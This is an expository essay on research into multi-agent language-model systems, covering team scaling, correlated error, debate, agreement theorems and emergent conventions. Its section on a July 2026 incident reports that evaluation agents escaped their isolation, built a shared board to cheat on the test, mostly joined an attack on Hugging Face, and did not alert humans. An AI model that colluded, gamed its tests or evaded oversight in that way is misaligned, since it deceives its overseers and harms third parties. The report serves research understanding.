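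Teams gained on the exam even though a single attempt was right 64.3% of the time, so the 45% threshold doesn't hold in general. But the extra compute helped most where a single attempt usually failed. The largest budgets raised average accuracy across all the methods from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and only from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones.

The 1.3-point lead is small. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, although comparing methods on the same questions is more precise. Wunderlich and colleagues also reported the best result from several versions of each method, which favours methods with more settings to try.

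A team can do worse than agents working separately even when the task divides neatly. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct. In the team version, software split each proof into smaller goals and sent them to separate agents, and a proof checker rejected any false step. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of the problems when each agent worked on a whole problem and 66.7% as a team. GPT-5 also did worse as a team, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better. The team had up to 1,024 turns per problem and the agents working separately had 512, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the team's lower scores.

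### Scaling up and scaling out

Someone with a fixed amount of compute can scale up, by giving one agent more time to think, or scale out, by running more agents. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when scaling out should do better on yes-or-no questions. If an agent is right with probability p, its edge over guessing is 2p − 1, so an agent that is right 52.5% of the time has an edge of 0.05.

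The simplest team sends every report to one central reader. If this reader could take in everything, no hierarchy would do better, because summarizing can lose information but never adds any. But today's language models can read only a limited amount at once. A model with room for 100,000 tokens can read 100 reports of 1,000 tokens each, so a larger team needs layers. Three layers of such readers could cover a million agents, but each layer receives only what the one below passes on.

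Suppose that agents vote in groups of b, each group sends its majority verdict upwards, and groups of these verdicts vote again. Liu and colleagues show that each layer multiplies a small edge by

$$\alpha = \gamma\,[\,r + (1-r)\,g_b\,].$$

Here g_b is the gain from a vote among b independent members, which is 1.5 for three members and 1.875 for five. The correlation r measures how much the members' mistakes overlap. The fidelity γ is 1 if every message arrives correctly and 0 if messages are pure noise.

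If α is above 1, a deep hierarchy turns many weak opinions into a stronger one, up to a ceiling set by the quality of the messages. If α is 1 or less, every added layer brings the result closer to a coin toss. For example, in groups of five where 20% of the votes arrive reversed, γ is 0.6. The hierarchy works if the members are independent, since α is then 1.125, but fails at a correlation of 0.5, where α is 0.86. The sudden switch, which comes at a correlation of about 0.24 in this example, is the "phase transition" of the title.

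A hierarchy that works may still be a worse use of a compute budget than a single agent. While a team's edge is small, it grows with the number of agents to the power s, where s = log α / log b. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's edge grows with its compute to the power β, so adding agents is better in the long run only if s is greater than β. With groups of five, a correlation of 0.1 and 5% of votes reversed, s is about 0.3. A hundredfold increase in budget then multiplies the team's edge by about 3.9, compared with 2.5 for a single agent if β is 0.2 and 6.3 if β is 0.4. Even if β is 0.2, a small team might do worse than a single agent, because messages also use compute.

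For hierarchies that pass on only a yes or no, s cannot exceed 0.5. If extra thinking improves a single agent faster than that, no such hierarchy can catch up. Chains of agents do even worse when the later agents add no evidence. If each handover reverses 5% of verdicts, a verdict that starts 90% reliable is 64% reliable after ten handovers.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory only in simulations that follow its assumptions, and they did not measure r for any real model. They cite Kim and colleagues' results as consistent with the theory, which is weaker support than a test of its numerical predictions would be.

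### Why a hundred copies can count as two

Correlated error matters even when every message arrives perfectly. Suppose n modules estimate how much iron an asteroid contains, each estimate has an error variance of v, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

The average of independent estimates would have a variance of v/n. The n modules are therefore worth only

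$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At r = 0.1, a hundred copies count as 100/10.9, or about 9. At r = 0.5, they count as 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more copies barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r. Even a billion copies would count as fewer than 10 in the first case and fewer than 2 in the second.

Voting has the same problem, though it follows a slightly different rule. In the model Liu and colleagues use, all members cast the same vote a fraction r of the time and vote independently otherwise. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of a very large group is almost always right when r = 0, but right only 80% of the time when r = 0.5.

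A mature optimizer would have reason to keep its parts different even though they share a goal. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100 identical surveying modules whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The error of their average has a variance of 0.505. If it replaced them with 100 modules of varied design, each with a variance of 1.5 but a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average would fall to 0.16, about a third as much, even though each new module is less accurate than the one it replaced. Identical programs that receive identical data and use no randomness have a correlation of 1, so a thousand of them are no more accurate than one, though the extras can serve as spares.

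The modules have to differ in methods or evidence. Different goals might also lead to different mistakes, but they would give the modules reasons to mislead each other. Different evidence may be easier to arrange, since two identical modules with separate telescopes don't share the faults of one telescope. But it can't correct a flaw in the modules' shared design, such as a wrong assumption about how iron reflects light.

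Experiments with mixed teams give this argument only weak support so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralized ones scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But the researchers didn't choose the models for making different mistakes, and even models from different companies may share many mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

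### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can sometimes do the specialised work of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) turns each member of a team into a skill, a short description with instructions for one kind of job. A team for school mathematics might have one agent to break a problem into steps, another to solve it and a third to check the answer. A single agent can follow all three sets of instructions in turn.

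Li compared a single agent with a team of agents on three sets of tasks, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Replacing the team with a single agent lowered accuracy in mathematics from 94% to 92% and raised it from 84% to 88% on questions that require combining several facts. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code was valid, not whether it worked. On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long, largely because it avoided sending the same background to several agents.

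According to Li, a single agent can replace a team with this method only if the team's members can take turns without losing information, everything they know is in a shared record, and they all run on the same model. The method fails for teams that depend on independent attempts, private information, opposed roles or different models. For example, one agent can replace a writer and a critic who take turns on a draft, but not a hundred surveyors who are useful because their mistakes are independent.

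A growing library causes a different problem, because the agent has to pick the right skill from more options. Li tested how accurately GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the skill that suited a task from libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, fell to half its maximum at about 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o mini, and was about 20% at 200. Li compares the drop to a phase transition, although the fitted curve falls fairly smoothly.

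Similar skills caused much of the error. With 20 clearly distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. With ten pairs of easily confused skills, such as calculating a sum and an average, accuracy was 18–30 points lower. The length of the instructions had little effect on accuracy.

Grouping the skills should help, and Li's first results supported this. An agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time among about 15 options could first pick one of 15 groups and then one of the 15 skills in that group, which would find the right one among 225 skills about 90% of the time. This design keeps a single controller and a shared body of knowledge, with most of its variety in stored instructions. A mature optimizer could use it within one data centre, but distant modules would inevitably have private information.

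### Which limits would remain

The numerical thresholds in these studies are specific to the models tested. A mature optimizer might choose accurately among a million skills, and its planners could read far more than 100,000 tokens at once. Liu and colleagues' argument implies that greater reading capacity favours a single centre, as long as reports can reach it in time and without using too many resources. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same instructions without adapting them to teamwork. Modules designed to work together would probably waste fewer turns.

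Better communication between agents would reduce the losses further. Today's agents mostly communicate in sentences, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models could exchange their internal states directly instead. This would be easiest between modules of the same design, because they represent things in the same way. But those modules would also be the most likely to share mistakes, so a system that needs both easy communication and protection against shared mistakes might use one design for routine work and a few others to check important decisions.

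The order of steps in a task is harder to change. No planner, however capable, can use the result of an experiment before the experiment ends, and adding a second planner doesn't make it end sooner. The 70% loss in Minecraft is still a poor estimate of the loss for a modular optimizer, because it came from splitting a job that one agent should have kept. A system able to recognise such jobs could give each to a single module and use teams only for work that can be divided, such as surveying a thousand asteroids.

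Correlated error would remain wherever the modules could still be wrong. Once they could all calculate the strength of a steel beam almost perfectly, varying their designs would add almost nothing. Varied designs would be most useful for uncertain decisions that the system couldn't reverse, such as which kind of probe to send to a galaxy that no later message could reach.

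## Debate inside one reasoning model

Separate agents use resources to send each other arguments, but a single model can write both sides itself. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. Developers train it by rewarding correct answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these traces work like a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise, and that this partly explains why reasoning models do better than ordinary language models. The title recalls Minsky's society of mind, but his agents mostly settled conflicts by takeover, while the voices in a trace appear to give reasons.

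### Voices in the working

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared each with an ordinary chat model built on the same base: DeepSeek-V3 for R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B for QwQ. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as a judge and counted four behaviours in each trace:

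- Question-answering: the text asks a question and then answers it.
- Perspective shift: the text moves to a different idea or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the text contradicts or corrects an earlier view, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: the text combines conflicting views into one.

The table compares each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, in the share of traces that showed a behaviour more than once. The analysis compares models on the same problems and adjusts for trace length.

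| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | – | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour most like a debate, but the main text reports a difference in conflict only for QwQ. However, on one chemistry problem R1 clearly corrected its own mistake about which ring-shaped molecule was involved, then considered a side reaction and ruled it out. V3 worked through the same problem without these checks and got it wrong. These behaviours were more common on harder problems and rare on simple logic.

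The judge also estimated how many "perspectives" each trace contained and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one. In one chemistry trace it found five, including a sceptical checker and an expert at recalling similar reactions. R1's perspectives differed from one another more than V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness.

### Making a model more surprised

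To test whether the conversational style improves reasoning, Kim, Lai and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had learned from R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of simpler patterns. From 32,768 patterns, they chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!", which express surprise or realisation. As the model wrote each token, they added this pattern d, multiplied by a strength s, to the model's state h:

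$$h' = h + s\,d.$$

The test consisted of 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. For example, the model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution would be (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% with s at 10 and fell to 23.8% with s at −10.

This is good evidence that the surprise pattern affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random non-conversational ones, so most of the 28-point gain seems specific to surprise. Strengthening the surprise pattern also led to about 5.8 more checks of the result against the target per puzzle and about 1.1 more conflicts of perspective, though only the second figure adjusts for length. A person working alone might also say "Oh!" on noticing a mistake and then check the answer again. However,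 in the researchers' statistical breakdown, checking and similar strategies accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. The rest could come from the conversation or from something nobody measured.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Kim, Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the same kind of puzzle. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Dialogue earned no reward. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model's reasoning included more self-questioning and self-contradiction, but hardly any more reconciliation. By step 120 it was writing "we" and remarks like "Again no luck". Perspective shifts became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

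In a further experiment, models studied 500 worked examples before this training began. Some saw dialogues among two to four characters, and others saw monologues that solved the same problems correctly. At step 40, the Qwen models that had studied dialogues reached about 38%, compared with 28% for those that had studied monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Models that had studied dialogues about arithmetic also learned to spot false political headlines faster than models without that preparation.

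The dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters try a combination that fails, and one of them starts to recalculate. The sample monologue goes directly to the solution and checks it once. The dialogues may have taught the models to recover from mistakes, and monologues with the same false starts might have done the same. The Qwen model trained without either kind of example also caught up eventually, so for Qwen the dialogues mostly saved time.

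### Several voices or one process

The judge is an obvious weakness, since a language model trained on human conversation may identify a new speaker wherever a text changes direction. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can tell real people apart, but because every debate had at least two speakers, it doesn't show that the judge would count only one when a single person writes down her doubts and answers them.

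The researchers' best reply is that the diversity also appears inside the network. Strengthening surprise activated a wider range of patterns related to personality and expertise, even after they adjusted for length. This evidence doesn't depend on a count of speakers, although a language model labelled the patterns. But the same result could occur without separate speakers, because a pattern for frustration could be active whenever the text expresses frustration, whoever is supposed to be talking.

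Human writing could also explain why the models' reasoning takes the form of conversation, but it can't be the whole explanation for the style. R1 and V3 come from the same base model, and the small Qwen model became more conversational when only correct answers earned a substantial reward. If people usually introduce a correction with "wait, no", training that rewards correction will produce more of that phrase. A system that had learned from something other than human text might check its work just as often without producing anything that looked like talk.

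*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models, including R1, generally did no better than their ordinary counterparts on tests of keeping track of what different people believe. This is mild evidence against the social interpretation, since one might expect a model that simulates a society to be better at this. The evidence is only mild because the reasoning models did far better on one of the tests when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

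Kim, Lai and colleagues say they take no position on whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The second is the weaker claim and fits their evidence equally well. The same network writes every voice and can read everything written so far, so no voice has its own evidence or can block the next sentence. Internal debate requires parts that have reached different conclusions, but a trace may come from one process revising its conclusions. The experiments do support the claim that proposing, doubting and revising can help a single system with a single training objective.

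### Why agents with one goal should agree

Separate modules can have different evidence, so they have more to argue about than the voices in a trace. In 1976, however, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a limit on disagreement between ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their probabilities correctly on all their evidence. If two of them start from the same prior, and their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if their evidence differs. Estimates are common knowledge when both reasoners know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

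*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. In the example, it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y. John's estimate is X in every possible situation where this is common knowledge, so somebody who knew only that the real situation was one of these should also estimate X. By the same reasoning about Mary, that person should estimate Y. A single person with a single prior has only one estimate, so X and Y are equal.

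The witnesses can reach agreement by sharing only their estimates, without describing their evidence. Suppose one probe surveys two-thirds of an asteroid and another surveys the remaining third, and each region is equally likely to be all iron or all rock. The first probe finds iron and estimates that the asteroid is 83% iron (its own two-thirds plus half of the other third). The second finds rock and estimates 33%. When the second receives the 83% estimate, it can infer that the first found iron, so it changes its own estimate to 67%. When the first receives the new estimate, it infers that the second found rock and also changes its estimate to 67%.

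Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long such an exchange might take in general. Two agents with the same prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. They will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, however much each agent knows. The proof follows the average square of the estimates over all the situations that the prior allows. After each message, the average for the listener's new estimate exceeds the average for the speaker's estimate by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, every message therefore adds more than δε². The estimates never exceed 1, so neither does the average square, and the disagreement must end before the total passes 1.

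The bound is a worst case, but a thousand alternating messages between ironworks fifty light years apart would take 50,000 years. Aaronson also constructed a problem that takes nearly 1/ε² messages if the agents announce their estimates in turn, but only two if each sends the other a single batch of partly scrambled data. Distant modules would probably do better to send their evidence in bulk than to argue point by point.

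The modules can also agree on a wrong answer if they share a mistaken prior. Aaronson's guarantee is likewise only as reliable as the prior, since δ is a probability that the agents themselves assign. But the theorem doesn't require perfect common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a version in which estimates that are nearly common knowledge can differ only by a limited amount.

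### Limited computation and different priors

Real modules can't do all the calculations an ideal Bayesian would. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate ideal ones, but the work it requires grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. He says the procedure isn't practical.

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson considered two "Bayesian wannabes", agents who lack the computing power to be ideal Bayesians but want their estimates to be as close as possible to an ideal Bayesian's. If both accept certain easily computed consistency rules, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. That average is the same whatever the state of the world, so private information about the world is irrelevant to it, and the disagreement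 is ultimately about how well each agent reasons.

For example, two modules with the same data about a furnace wall might predict different lifetimes because their simulations use different shortcuts. If they keep disagreeing, at least one must estimate that the other's shortcut usually errs in one direction. They could test this by running both simulations on a thousand old walls with known lifetimes. Two copies of one module would have even less reason to keep disagreeing, since neither has grounds to rate its own reasoning above the other's. A disagreement could last much longer where no test cases exist, as with the first probe to another galaxy.

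Aumann's other condition, the common prior, is harder to judge for machines that learn separately. Two modules that start with the same prior and see different evidence still have the same prior, and their later opinions differ only because of evidence they could exchange. But a neural network doesn't keep its starting assumptions separate from what it has learned, and two networks that start with random differences may learn different things from the same data. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers agents who must first establish a common prior. In the worst case, the number of extra messages this takes grows with the square of the number of agents and with the size of the problem, whereas Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the size of the problem. A mature optimizer could avoid much of this by giving all its modules the same explicit prior before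 they separated.

### What debate adds to a vote

Experiments with copies of language models suggest that discussion often adds little, for a reason related to these theorems. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of tasks to groups of five copies. Some groups voted immediately, while in others the copies read each other's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before voting. The table gives average accuracy.

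| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than an immediate vote on a few of the tasks. On common-sense questions, for example, the Qwen copies scored 85.7% with the best form of debate and 83.0% with the vote.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five copies each have a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four of them give the right answer, the weights become 7 and 3, and the probability rises to 0.7. If only two do, it falls to 0.5. On average three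 are right, which leaves it at 0.6. In general, if p is a copy's probability of giving the right answer at round t, and the copies it hears from have the same average probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{the previous round}] = p_{t-1}.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can make the copies more or less accurate, but debate doesn't make them more accurate on average. Voting does improve the group's answer, since if each of five independent copies is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If a debate that didn't change their average accuracy first brought all five to the same answer, that answer would be right only 60% of the time, because there would be no independent votes left to combine.

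The average accuracy of the copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But debate seems to have hurt the Qwen copies on arithmetic. After three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, their vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 99% without debate and 81% for a single copy. More fundamentally, the copies in the model count answers and ignore reasons. An agent that could recognise a valid proof would be persuaded more often by right answers than by wrong ones, so its accuracy would tend to rise.

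Several changes have this effect. Choi and colleagues tried an "oracle" that kept any correct answer from changing, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers. Two practical substitutes favoured the previous round's majority and reached about 75–76%, slightly below a simple vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that more varied first answers improve the starting point without changing the martingale. Giving more weight to confident answers creates an upward trend if confident answers are more often correct. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training can have the same effect if it makes each agent's private criticism of the discussion favour the truth.

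Agents told to care about the truth can still abandon correct answers during debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told models they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce how often the models dropped a correct answer after reading other agents' solutions, and in many cases they did so more often. A shared goal removes the motive to mislead, but agents also need a way to distinguish good arguments from popular ones.

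### What would be worth arguing about

The parts of a mature optimizer would have the most reason to exchange evidence when they had seen different things. Between ideal reasoners the exchange would be short, and much of it would resemble two laboratories sharing data more than a debate.

Checking would remain useful wherever an answer is harder to find than to verify. One module might spend a year designing a furnace, and another might find a flaw in the design in an hour. The two could have a real debate about the design, even though they had the same goal and may have started from the same data. The small Qwen model needed fewer changes of approach as it improved, and R1's reasoning rarely included internal debate on easy problems. A mature optimizer would probably reserve this kind of debate for problems at the edge of its ability.

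The optimizer could also assign modules to opposite sides of a debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the instructions give each debater an answer to defend and a judge makes the decision. The instructions call the overall task "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". The agreement theorems don't apply to what such debaters say, because their statements are not their honest estimates. A module arguing that a furnace will crack may estimate that the furnace is safe, so the judge should treat its case as the result of a search for flaws, not as testimony. The arrangement is safe only if the role ends with the task, because a critic that came to value winning for its own sake would have drifted from the goal.

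Conflict over aims is different because evidence can't settle it. A module that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes staples could agree on the probability of every event and still compete for steel. Modules with the same final goal would have no such conflict unless their values drifted or they interpreted the goal differently, for example if they disagreed about whether plastic paperclips count. Discussion could settle that disagreement only if both modules accepted a further standard, such as what the original programmer meant.

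## Conventions and message boards among copies of a model

In some disagreements, agreeing on an option matters more than which option the parts choose. Drivers can keep to the left or the right, and modules can use any name for a furnace that the others recognise. These shared choices are called conventions, and they are the simplest kind of culture to look for among copies of one model. A convention counts as culture if the copies learned it from one another, it persists, and it can differ between groups.

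### A naming game with 24 copies

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for conventions in groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, including its partners' choices. The agents weren't told that they belonged to a larger group, and they were rewarded only for matching their current partner.

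Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on a single letter by about round 15, while groups on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed. Different groups could settle on different letters, so the result meets all three conditions, although the culture consists of only one custom.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from chance. After one game, an agent almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. The bias appeared in the third game. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then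 with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56%. More agents therefore matched on M, which made it still more popular.

A shared bias of this kind makes separate groups more alike. If each group independently settles on M with probability q, the chance that two groups end up with different letters is

$$2q(1-q).$$

If two groups of identical modules independently choose between two conventions, and each group has probability q of choosing the first, the chance that they choose differently is 50% when q is 0.5 but only 18% when q is 0.9. The two groups could therefore adopt the same convention without exchanging a message.

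The researchers also tested how stable an established convention was by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups were larger and their agents had shorter memories. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any added agents, even when every agent began with it.

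Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that nobody can distinguish such results from the effects of training text. The naming game is a classic experiment, so a model that has read about it may reproduce the known result. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, which memorised text alone does not easily explain.

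The objection casts doubt on whether the agents' readiness to coordinate is their own discovery, but it does less to undermine the claim that they learn from each other. Even if an agent knows that groups usually reach agreement, it still has to use its partners' choices to tell whether its group will agree on Q or M.

### Why separate groups come out alike

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that even models from different companies give similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example in several ways and did not find the two clusters. They also criticised the earlier paper's baseline, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to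 unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They left open whether the hivemind is real.

Models that learn from much of the same text can agree without any contact, so similar answers are not evidence of culture. Similar answers also make lasting differences between groups less likely, and conversation within a group doesn't necessarily produce them.

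Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, with 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of n proposals contains. It starts from a table K of how similar each proposal is to every other. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n (numbers that summarise the table's structure), the score is

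$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

Four unrelated proposals score 4, two pairs of identical proposals score 2, and four identical proposals score 1.

As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 ideas to 3.3. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that ran the agents in most of the tests. Within a session, ideas kept spreading out around the agreed direction. Variety was lost between sessions, as groups with no contact tended to arrive at similar proposals.

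Agents started with more varied ideas when they wrote them down before reading anyone else's, and splitting agents into subgroups kept criticism going for longer. However, subgroups reduced variety with the reasoning model o1-mini, so their effect may depend on the model.

Hong and Yoon (2026), in *When Models Choose the Question*, found a similar narrowing when agents chose what to discuss. They ran 576 forums in which copies of one model read a chapter of a children's philosophical novel. Most copies had instructions to adopt an attitude such as cowardice or rashness. Each copy proposed a question alone, rewrote it after an exchange of comments, and then voted. The share of questions that offered two explicit alternatives rose by 45 percentage points after the rewrite. In 85% of the 192 forums that Hong and Yoon compared closely with the text, discussion concentrated on issues the novel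 had already spelled out.

The forums mostly narrowed in the same direction, although nothing passed between them. Hong and Yoon didn't separate the influence of other participants from the effect of writing a second question, so copies working alone might have narrowed in the same way. Either way, the forums developed a style common to all of them more readily than styles of their own.

### The message board of July 2026

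The best evidence that copies can learn customs from one another comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents on a test of computer-security skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, many after receiving tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The AI evaluation group METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, largely about how to cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

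The agents took on different roles. One became a coordinator after it received a file of notes from an earlier agent that had the same task and less computation left. While it was active, the coordinator issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Other agents passed assignments on, took charge of shared files or recruited volunteers.

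The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could post HOLD to keep others from changing something, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only one agent was supposed to write there. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and went ahead when no veto came. The agent responsible for the file later thanked it. The rules didn't always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan. When one agent's work was overwritten despite a HOLD, it suspected somebody "reckless or malign".

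The custom of keeping personal inboxes dates from 9 July, when an agent created one on the board that nobody used. About five hours later, a different agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main message list had become too long, and its correspondents gradually began to use its inbox. Several hours after that, another agent inspected a newer inbox, called it a "new convention" in its reasoning and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

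Agents also began to sign messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and a later wave of agents picked up the practice from the board. The investigators did not study this later wave in detail.

The agents also debated one another. When some agents' working environments restarted unexpectedly, others suggested that memory errors were the cause. The theory lost support after agents whose environments had restarted without heavy memory use reported this. In an exchange about ethics, one agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, a second agent vetoed the request as manipulation, and the first complied.

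Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part, in many cases because they were inactive at the time. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another limited what it would do. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

By the definition of culture, the board clearly shows learning and some persistence. It is much weaker evidence of differences between groups, because these customs developed on one main board, with no similar community to compare it with. About 95% of the agents ran on one research model, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Agents had also used unsanctioned boards during training since May, so training may have encouraged some of the habits. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily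 on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that this may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was.

### Moltbook and the lack of influence

A larger population produced much less social learning. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, reported over 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each day. The daily averages soon became almost identical, but individual posts remained very different.

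The stable average is weak evidence of a community. With tens of thousands of posts a day, it would be stable even if no agent read another's posts, just as a large city's average height barely changes from day to day. The results for individual agents are more informative. Their posts changed little in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent kept a leading position, and the agents had no shared memory of who or what had been important on the site. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

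They treat every participant as an agent, but human involvement is hard to rule out. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the network, notes that the site seemed to do little or nothing to check whether a human or an agent was operating an account. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Without a measure of how much of the content humans wrote or directed, differences among the posts could partly reflect differences among the agents' owners.

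Moltbook's agents had little reason to adopt each other's habits. But in the naming game, matching a partner earned points, and on the July board, an inbox helped an agent find its messages. Copying seems to depend more on whether it is useful than on how many agents are in contact.

### Customs under a single goal

The modules of a mature optimizer would often benefit from copying each other, since joint work requires common names, formats and rules about who acts first. With a shared final goal, they would also cooperate more readily than the agents on the July board, which had separate tasks. Some of those agents still risked failing their own task to gain information for the rest, occasionally after others pressured them.

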